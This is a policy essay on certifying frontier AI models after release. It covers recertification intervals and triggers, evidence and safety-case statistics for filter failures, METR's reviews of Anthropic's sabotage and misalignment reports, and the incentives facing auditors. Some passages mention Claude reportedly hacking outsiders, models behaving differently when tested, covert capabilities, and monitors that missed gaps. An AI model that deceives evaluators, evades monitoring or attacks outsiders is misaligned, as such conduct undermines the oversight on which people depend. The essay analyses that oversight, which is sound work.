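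Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon do not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

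Tidy test tasks may also overstate how fast AI is improving at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons than METR's trend would suggest. He argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected from METR's chart. METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam's objection is a good reason not to use the table to forecast what AI will do in an office, but a certifier also has to worry about well-defined tasks, such as finding a flaw in a particular piece of software.

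Task length does not measure danger either. A model that can complete 16-hour programming tasks may be no better at answering questions about pathogens than one limited to two-hour tasks. The trend toward longer tasks also compares successive models, so it matters less when a certificate covers a single version with fixed parameters, though attackers can use newer models to help them get past that version's filters. The trend is more relevant if the certificate covers a product that the developer keeps updating under the same name.

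Stelling and colleagues note that Microsoft already tests the models covered by its framework at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a legislature that wanted capability to no more than double between reviews would need to schedule them just over four months apart.

### Changes that should not wait for the next date

Some events can make a certificate out of date before it expires. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a six-month certificate issued in June would have had about five months left. A rule could require a new review within, say, 14 days of a serious incident, and also when the developer modifies the model, weakens a safeguard or gives the model a new tool.

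*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and the way users reach it. The certificate should also define which material changes require a new evaluation. Developers would tell their auditors about changes in advance, and auditors would avoid overreacting to small ones.

Weakened safeguards are fairly easy to define. If the certificate names a filter and its settings, the developer must ask before loosening them but can tighten them freely. New tools are also easy to list. With new tools, a model that could only write text in March may be able to run programs or order laboratory supplies in April, without any change to its parameters. The certificate could name the permitted tools and require a review before the developer adds any that could cause serious harm.

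It is harder to decide which changes to the model itself should require recertification. Developers update hosted models often, and fully reviewing every correction to a model's tone would waste time. California's SB 53 leaves unclear which modifications are substantial enough to require a new transparency report. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus on how much a model's capabilities must change before it needs a new certificate, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material.

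One option is to count the computing power used for further training. Regulators can check this number, but it is a poor guide to risk. A developer might use very little computing power to fine-tune away a model's refusals, or a great deal to improve its translation. Another option is to repeat a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and require a review if the score rises by, for example, 10%. The developer should then compare each new version with the last certified one, not the version just before it. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised the score by 4% would raise it by 48% in total without requiring a review.

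The developer usually learns of a problem first, and it may keep quiet if reporting will bring a costly review. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a company that can disclose its own breaches. In the model, the regulator gets the most compliance by inspecting on fixed dates and suspending inspections while the company is reporting a breach. This result differs from the case for random inspection partly because the regulator can also learn about breaches from the company. Similarly, if a developer reports a weak filter, an AI certifier could give it time to repair the filter under agreed restrictions, and could treat a concealed weakness as grounds for refusing certification.

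Customers, employees and outside researchers can also report problems. Varas and colleagues find that inspections often become more frequent when bad news can reach the regulator from other sources. Restaurant inspectors already respond to complaints this way. But slow changes may not produce a single event that anyone would report. If attackers get a little better at evading a filter each week, the certifier may not learn of it until the next scheduled review.

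### The objection to frequent certification

The cost of frequent certification could drive out smaller developers. Suppose a full review costs $5 million. Four reviews a year would cost 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company might welcome a rule that burdened its smaller rivals.

Qualified reviewers would also be scarce. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some releases for lack of capacity. Its 11-week investigation at Anthropic would have filled most of a quarterly cycle. If ten developers each had three certified models, and each full review occupied one team for 11 weeks, quarterly reviews would require about 29 teams working 46 weeks a year, and annual reviews about seven. Anthropic's rushed tests in 2024 suggest that developers' staff would struggle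 too.

These are strong objections to a full review of every model every three months, but a regulator could check often with less work, for example by reserving the shortest intervals for the models that could do the most harm. Microsoft similarly uses a quick test to identify which models have frontier capabilities, then assesses those models more deeply. Tiers based only on revenue would protect small companies, but they would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

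A regulator could also base the interval on past performance. Varas and colleagues describe a British system that inspected inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. An AI developer with a good record could earn a longer interval, which would give it something extra to lose. However, a good record with last year's model is weaker evidence about a new model than a school's past results are about that school.

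Short updates between full reviews would save more of the reviewers' time. Each update would list what had changed since the last full review and provide new evidence only on those points. If an update took a team one week, an annual review with three updates would need about nine teams in the example above, instead of 29. But old assumptions might not be re-examined until the next full review, so the certifier would need the power to order one early.

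Some checks can be automated and run daily. For example, a program could send a changing set of test questions to the live filter each night and alert the certifier if more got through than before. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends combining annual audits with more frequent audits of fast-changing risks and continuous monitoring of controls that can be checked automatically. Automation spares staff from repeated requests for logs and reports, but the company first has to build the monitoring system and employ people to maintain it. That cost would be hardest on small developers, so a regulator might provide shared tools. Automated checks also cannot establish whether a safety case omits a threat.

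*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the pace of AI progress probably already justifies having outside evaluators work inside companies continuously. It points out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and that a federal bank regulator keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Resident evaluators could investigate a change when it happened and check later that a repair still worked.

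Resident reviewers would add to the demand for qualified staff, and they might grow too close to the people they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the residents' findings. A regulator short of qualified staff could place residents only at the few companies with the most dangerous models, and rely on scheduled reviews and surprise tests for the rest.

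## What evidence can support a certificate

A certifier can draw on seven main kinds of evidence when reviewing a released model, whether they review it twice a year or work inside the company. The developer holds most of these kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What the model can do with given tools and time | Developer; outsiders can repeat many of them on a hosted model | When the model or its tools change, or when models reach the top of the scale |
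| Tests of safeguards | Whether skilled attackers can get past the filters | Developer and the testers it hires | Within days, if a new trick spreads or someone changes a setting |
| Usage monitoring | What users and models do in practice | Developer, and cloud companies that run the model | Constantly, because last month's logs describe last month |
| Incident records | Harm and near misses that somebody noticed | Developer, customers, victims | A past incident remains a fact, but a clean record needs updating every day |
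| Internal documents | What managers knew, promised and decided | Developer | Over months, or at once after a reorganisation |
| Staff interviews | How people really do the work | Employees | When people change jobs or procedures change |
| Safety case | Whether the other evidence adds up to the conclusion | Developer | As soon as an important assumption fails |

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

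Capability tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. Breaking into a well-defended practice network proves that a model is able to, but a failure may mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Tests also become less informative once every new model scores close to the maximum, because the scores no longer separate a competent model from a much better one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the security aspects of that report, this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic kept its "low" rating for that risk, but with noticeably less confidence.

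The results of safeguard tests depend heavily on how the tests are designed. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned other developers about this. Results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or just reorder the answers. People who want dangerous information also tend to escalate gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth, which a test of 10,000 single questions would miss.

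A filter can also score perfectly by blocking everything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that the company's biological filters, which let very little through, also block many legitimate requests. In a reply that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. A certifier should therefore count both the harmful questions a filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks.

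Usage monitoring provides evidence from real requests instead of artificial test questions, but the monitor may be broken. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that it had failed to notice for eleven months. It then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. If certificates had been due every six months, the gap would have spanned at least one review and probably two. A certifier who read only a description of the classifiers would have approved them each time, while one who slipped dangerous-looking requests into the live traffic and checked whether the monitor flagged them might have found the gap.

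Incidents show that something can go wrong, though people may disagree about why it did. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the model had misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The cause matters to a certifier because the developer can correct a wrong setting, but if the model's goals contributed, the model needs a new review. The certifier would want the original logs as well as the company's account of them.

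A released model's record without major incidents is also some evidence of its safety. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model would act against the people relying on it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is not available before launch, but a certifier has more of it at each renewal.

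Documents and interviews help explain the test results. For the same review, METR (2026) read passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on staff interviews. An engineer may mention that a required test takes three days but the team usually has only one, which no one could learn from a test score. However, employees may be loyal to the company or afraid of it, and each sees only part of the work.

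### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case organizes tests, logs and documents into an argument that readers can check step by step. The writer starts with a conclusion, such as "this model is very unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims until a test or a record can support each one. When a test goes out of date, the reader can see which claims depended on it.

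*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made an argument of this kind as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had been missed.

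Anthropic concludes from four judgements that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial. It also thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that the training it actually used produced the problem. Based on its alignment assessment, which investigated how the models behave, it considers the problem "unlikely".

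Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent. Two tests that each miss 20% of misaligned models will together miss 4% if they fail for unrelated reasons, but still 20% if they miss the same models. A certifier should therefore look for weaknesses that several claims share. Anthropic names a few, including the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger. That would undermine both the argument from earlier models and some of the argument from past training experiments.

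One of the eight claims is that the developer's list of threats is sufficient. No test can establish that nobody has overlooked a danger, so a certifier can only ask specialists to look for threats the developer left out.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some claims in a safety case are numerical, and proving them can take a very large number of tests. Let p be the chance that a filter fails on one attempt. If testers make n independent attempts, the chance that none gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. When they see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives

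p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean attempts, the testers can say that the failure rate is below about 1%. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean attempts. The 95% describes the test: a filter that really failed once in 10,000 attempts would fail at least once in 95% of tests of this size. It does not mean that this particular filter has a 95% chance of being good enough.

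If one attempt gets through, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 47,000 attempts to reach the same conclusion. If two get through, they need about 63,000. A developer may prefer to repair the filter and restart the test, which is fair if the count also restarts and the certifier sees every test. Otherwise the developer could repeat the test until the filter passed by chance. A filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, but a developer that ran the whole test ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result to submit.

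Skilled people cannot make 30,000 attempts by hand. At ten minutes each, the attempts would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Testers would have to automate most of the work and have another AI model grade the answers, but the grader makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the failures, the number of attempts needed rises to 37,500. Anthropic advises other developers to check such graders against human experts.

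If people use a model 100 million times a day, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate still allows 10,000 failures a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of the model's entire traffic.

The certificate must also define what counts as a trial. A filter against biological weapons can let a dangerous answer through only when somebody asks for one. If a model is used 100 million times a day and one use in a million is such a request, the filter faces 100 trials a day, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lets one dangerous answer through every 100 days on average. The same failure rate across all uses would produce 10,000 failures a day, though a single answer about a pathogen might matter more than 10,000 wrong answers about train times.

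#### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers take 300 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have made 30,000 attempts, but a filter that recognises a question may recognise every version of it. In the worst case the 30,000 attempts are no more informative than 300, and the bound is 1%.

The attempts must also resemble real use. If testers send only single questions, but 1% of real use consists of long conversations in which the filter fails 5% of the time, those conversations alone produce 5 failures in every 10,000 uses. That is five times the certified limit, and it can happen even when testers follow their procedure perfectly. Attackers make the mismatch worse by looking for the setting where the filter is weakest and telling each other about it. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

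Updates create a further problem, because the clean trials were run only on the version that the testers had. The developer can argue that an update changed the model too little to matter, but it has to support that claim. If the developer updated the model every two weeks, a six-month certificate would cover 13 versions, and fully testing all 13 would take 390,000 attempts.

Ordinary use supplies far more trials than any laboratory. One day of 100 million uses with no detected failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100 million, provided the monitors caught every failure. If they caught only one failure in a thousand, the bound would be 3 in 100,000. A company that wants to rely on its clean record therefore has to show how good its monitoring is, for example by planting known failures and reporting how many the monitors find.

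### Why METR agreed with Anthropic and still called its report inadequate

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating on 20 October. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They had begun before Anthropic agreed to give METR staff employee-level access, and they worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, so they were in effect checking Anthropic's account of its evidence more than the evidence itself.

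Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. Its comments led to small changes that did not alter METR's conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Yet METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

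These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can be fairly sure that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe without knowing what it would do if it were. But the first judgement gets weaker with every new model. The report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 97 days before the review appeared. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that leading models could complete would have grown about 1.7-fold in that time. If METR had based its agreement mainly on strong safeguards, that agreement could have lasted as long as Anthropic maintained them.

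A certifier who accepted METR's reasoning could have allowed release to continue, but would have had good reason to issue a short-term certificate, limit it to the models in the report, and ask for better monitoring before the next certificate. A certifier who had read only the public version would have had less reason to ask about monitoring.

METR had raised a similar doubt in March, when it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 was. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and thought there might be more. A small miss like this causes little harm, but it gives the certifier a rare chance to see how much the developer's tests overlook.

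### How much assurance a certificate carries

METR's reviewers had much more access in some reviews than in others, and a reader who saw only "METR agrees" could not tell how deeply they had looked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the depth of a review. Auditors rely less on the company's own claims at each higher level.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more non-public information, requires them to depend less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally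 feasible when the paper was written. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Until an AAL-4 audit is possible, every certificate will rest partly on trust that the developer is not hiding something. A certificate can at least state the level of the audit behind it. METR's October review resembles an audit at the lower levels because it relied on a document the company wrote.

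METR's separate investigation of research at Anthropic went much further. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal documents and surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to hand over relevant information. METR reported that its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. A certifier with less information might have issued a certificate based on one of those earlier understandings.

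Giving an evaluator deeper access can leave the public less able to check its findings. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the company would have given the second whether or not the redacted pages also embarrassed it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. A certification law could require that disclosure and let a second reviewer read the whole file.

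The levels also raise the question of whether to examine a model or the company behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors can reach the wrong conclusion by testing one component as if it were the whole. A model may pass every test while the company stores the model's weights carelessly or lets a more capable unreleased version work unsupervised. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

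In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that such an assessment could be repeated periodically, and that this looked much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public launch. METR was describing its own project to its supporters, so it had an interest in making the comparison favorable. But its reasoning applies to continued release, because much of what can go wrong after launch happens elsewhere in the company.

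### What the certifier has to be convinced of

The same evidence can justify different answers if the law words the question differently. In one file, testers made 3,000 disguised requests for help with a pathogen at both the current and previous reviews, and none got past the filter.

A certifier who sees no filter failures in 3,000 attempts can sign if the law requires "no evidence of danger". If the law requires the developer to be "making progress", the certifier cannot tell whether it is, because a count of zero failures cannot improve. If the developer must have "shown" the filter "to be safe", and the law defines safe as a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the certifier has to refuse, because 3,000 attempts without a failure support a limit of only 1 in 1,000.

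The wording also affects how much testing a developer will want. A filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. If the developer pays for only 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 26%. Under the "no evidence of danger" rule, the developer could raise its chance of a certificate from about 5% to 74% by cancelling nine-tenths of the tests. If the developer had to show that the filter was safe, cancelling tests would leave it without the proof it needed.

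A "making progress" rule, like the one Congress wrote for El Salvador, can certify a filter that has improved but is still bad. If 200 of 1,000 dangerous requests got through in January and 100 in July, the failure rate has halved, but one request in ten still gets an answer. Such a rule may suit slow work like building a security team. For a filter that guards against mass casualties, the certificate should depend on a fixed limit on the share of dangerous requests that get through.

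The same problem arose in practice when METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on automated research. In May 2026, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe (METR, 2026). A developer can reach the right conclusion about risk without supporting it adequately, so a law has to specify whether the certifier should judge the conclusion or the argument for it.

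METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report and was based on far more evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This opinion would have supported a certificate that required low risk, but would have been a reason to refuse one that required proof that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so a certificate would have to state which version it applied.

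Anthropic's policy relies on what thezvi calls a "strong argument" standard, which leaves the company to make the case. This is sensible, but the company can also change the policy at any time, so thezvi concludes that the arrangement ultimately depends on trust. An outside certifier would have to decide how strong an argument must be, and two certifiers might well disagree.

A law that required proof of safety for every risk would probably fail, because nobody can run 300 million trials before each renewal or prove that a list of threats is complete. Honest certifiers would have to refuse every model, and officials would soon issue waivers to keep useful ones running. A more workable law could set numerical limits for failures that testers can count and, for other risks, require a safety case that the developer must defend against the certifier's objections. The developer should bear the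 burden of proof in both cases because it holds the evidence and decides how much testing to pay for.

### The danger of false assurance

A certificate could make people less careful. A hospital might drop its own tests of a model because the government had approved it, and a developer might point to the certificate after an accident. But the certifier may have examined only a small part of the company. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In his experience, auditors find real problems where they have time to look, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

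Krell is right that sampling is a poor way to find facts that appear in only one place. If a single email among 100,000 reveals that a manager switched off a safeguard, a certifier who reads 60 emails at random has a 0.06% chance of finding it. But sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of the company's access records show that somebody broke the security rules, 60 random records have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To learn about the single email, the certifier needs an employee willing to mention it, which is a strong reason to interview staff and protect them from retaliation.

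Careful wording can reduce the danger further. A certificate could state that testers made 30,000 attempts of named kinds on a named version of the model, that none succeeded, and that nobody tested conversations longer than ten messages. A hospital whose staff hold long conversations with the model would then know what it still had to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a standard report structure that covers the scope, level of assurance and reasoning. It also warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings become invalid automatically when a key assumption fails.

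Many users will never read any of this and will notice only that the model is still available, which they may take as approval. However, most already assume that a product on sale is reasonably safe, and at present they have mainly the developer's word for it. During the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers had a gap, the company, which had not noticed it, gave users false assurance.

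## Who certifies, and why it matters

A hospital that relies on a certificate needs to know how often the certifier would certify an unsafe model. Suppose informed outsiders believe, before any review, that a developer has a 70% chance of meeting its conditions. Among 1,000 such developers, 700 would comply and 300 would not. A strict certifier that passes 95% of the compliant developers and 20% of the others would issue 665 deserved certificates and 60 undeserved ones. A certificate from it should therefore raise the hospital's estimate of the chance that a developer complies from 70% to about 92%.

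A lenient certifier might pass 99% of the compliant developers and 90% of the others. It would issue 693 deserved certificates and 270 undeserved ones, so a certificate from it should raise the estimate only to about 72%.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a certificate = odds before × (share of compliant developers passed ÷ share of non-compliant developers passed)

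Before the review, the odds that the developer is compliant are 7 to 3. The strict certifier's signature multiplies them by 4.75, and the lenient one's by 1.1. Passing noncompliant developers weakens a signature as evidence more than failing compliant ones does. If the strict certifier passed 99% of compliant developers instead of 95%, the hospital's estimate would stay at about 92%. If it passed 10% of noncompliant developers instead of 20%, the estimate would rise to about 96%.

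A refusal should lower the estimated chance that a developer meets the conditions to about 13% if the certifier is strict and 19% if it is lenient. But the lenient certifier refuses only 30 of the 300 developers that break the conditions, while the strict one refuses 240.

The certificate doesn't show whether the strict or the lenient certifier issued it. A long run without a refusal is a warning sign, because the strict certifier would pass ten of these developers in a row only about 4% of the time, compared with 69% for the lenient one. But the run might also mean that nearly every developer complies. To find out, somebody has to re-examine a few that passed.

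### Auditors in Gujarat

Many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally chose its own auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system on 473 factories over two years.

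About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

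If every factory that the old auditors reported as over the limit really was, they still passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%, which made them almost exactly as bad as the lenient certifier in the example. A clean report should have raised the estimated chance that a factory complied from 41% to only 44%. If the new system cut false passes for particulates by the same 80%, a clean report would have raised that chance to about 80%.

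The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show which change had the largest effect. It does suggest that auditors under the old system knew how to measure smoke, because audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. An engineer could repeat the Gujarat auditors' measurements, but it would be harder to check a certifier's judgment of whether an AI developer's safety case is convincing.

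### When testers compete for customers

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Rules limited price competition, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers.

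The study was observational, and busy areas with many stations may differ from quieter ones in ways the researchers could not measure. But car owners mostly want to pass, and stations lose customers whose cars they fail, which is direct evidence of the pressure on stations to pass cars.

The finding complicates a popular argument for competition among AI verifiers. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements for the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom calling for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". He adds that they should be accountable for real-world outcomes, and the proposal depends heavily on that condition. Competition could help if developers wanted a demanding verifier to impress cautious customers such as banks. But a developer that just needs a signature to stay on the market is in the same position as the car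 owner.

Developers could also shop around. Suppose a company that breaks the conditions can hire strict certifiers one after another until one passes it. If the certifiers' mistakes are independent, the company's chance of getting a certificate rises from 20% with one certifier to 49% with three. The probability that a certified company meets the conditions would then fall from 92% to about 83%, even though every certifier is as strict as before. A law could make developers disclose every certifier they hire or drop. American public companies already have to announce a change of financial auditor within four business days.

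### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some manufacturers' employees act on its behalf. It does this because they know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, and because it doesn't have enough engineers to do all the work itself. The FAA used this system for Boeing's 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

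In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. Years earlier, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

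Their position made it hard to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, while the company had about 1,500 staff working under the delegation. The panel also found that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, but some people at the FAA who needed to know about the change did not.

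Flying became much safer during decades of delegated certification, so delegation does not inevitably fail. In Boeing's case, the people with authority lacked the knowledge held by people whose careers depended on the company. The same division could easily arise in AI certification, because the developer holds most of the evidence and employs many of the experts.

### The candidates for AI

| Certifier | Who chooses it | What it can see | What a strict decision may cost it | What a wrong certificate may cost it |
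|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nobody else | Everything | Its own revenue | Lawsuits and reputation |
| Hired auditor | Developer | What the contract allows | The next contract | Reputation, perhaps lawsuits |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer, so far | Much of the company, or an agreed part | Continued access | Reputation |
| Licensed verifier | Developer, unless the state assigns one | What the law or contract provides | The next contract, unless the state assigns it | Its licence |
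| Government institute | Legislature and executive | What developers offer or the law requires | Political support | Public criticism, rarely damages |
| Political office-holder | Voters, or whoever appoints the official | What officials and companies pass on | Allies, donors or a policy goal | Votes or the job |

#### The developer

A developer can certify its own model faster than anyone else can. It already has the logs and the staff who built the filters, and it doesn't have to share secrets with outsiders. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a version of this approach. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but government bodies have the power to check their claims.

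American carmakers self-certify that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the road safety agency buys some cars from dealers and tests them. A carmaker that certifies a bad design risks an expensive recall. This arrangement depends on standards that an outsider can test cars against and on an agency that does so.

Without those checks, a developer that refused to certify its own model would immediately lose revenue to prevent a harm that might never happen. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new auditor laws, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But in September, leaders of top AI companies met President Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State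 AI And Privacy Regulation*.

#### An auditor the developer hires

An outside auditor has no product to sell and may have seen how several developers handle the same problem. Outside auditors can also start work without a new government agency, which is one reason states such as Illinois have turned to audits. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a new profession of evaluators who audit AI systems for the companies that make them.

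Auditing on behalf of the developer is a weak arrangement because the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates what it may see and decides whether to hire it again, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. A fixed fee would not remove the pressure to be lenient if the auditor needed next year's contract. A well-known firm might refuse a bad client to protect its reputation, but only if somebody would later discover that it had been too lenient.

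### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Its post, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, whereas it could have blocked METR's earlier review of the August Risk Report. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

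OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their users, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to study how models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed.

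These arrangements address the problem at the FAA, where the outsiders knew too little. Four organisations with different methods may also notice different faults, although dividing the work into agreed scopes could leave areas that none of them checks. METR now works at both companies, so it can compare their practices, but an error in its methods could mislead readers about both.

Redactions and delays would cause more trouble for a certificate than for a research report. If a certification decision were due on 1 June and the developer delayed the assessors' findings until July, the certifier would have to decide without them. The assessors could instead send the certifier a complete report on time and publish a redacted version later.

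AI evaluators are somewhat less independent of the companies they evaluate than bank examiners are of banks. The federal agency that examines national banks employs the examiners, decides which banks they visit and sets the fee that the banks pay. A bank can't end the arrangement because it disliked a report. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, and no law requires the companies to invite them again.

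Even evaluators with good access feel this pressure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues. An evaluator that takes no money could still feel this pressure, because it needs access to do its work. Embedded evaluators are probably more useful as a source of evidence for a certifier than as the certifier, at least while the developer can ask them to leave.

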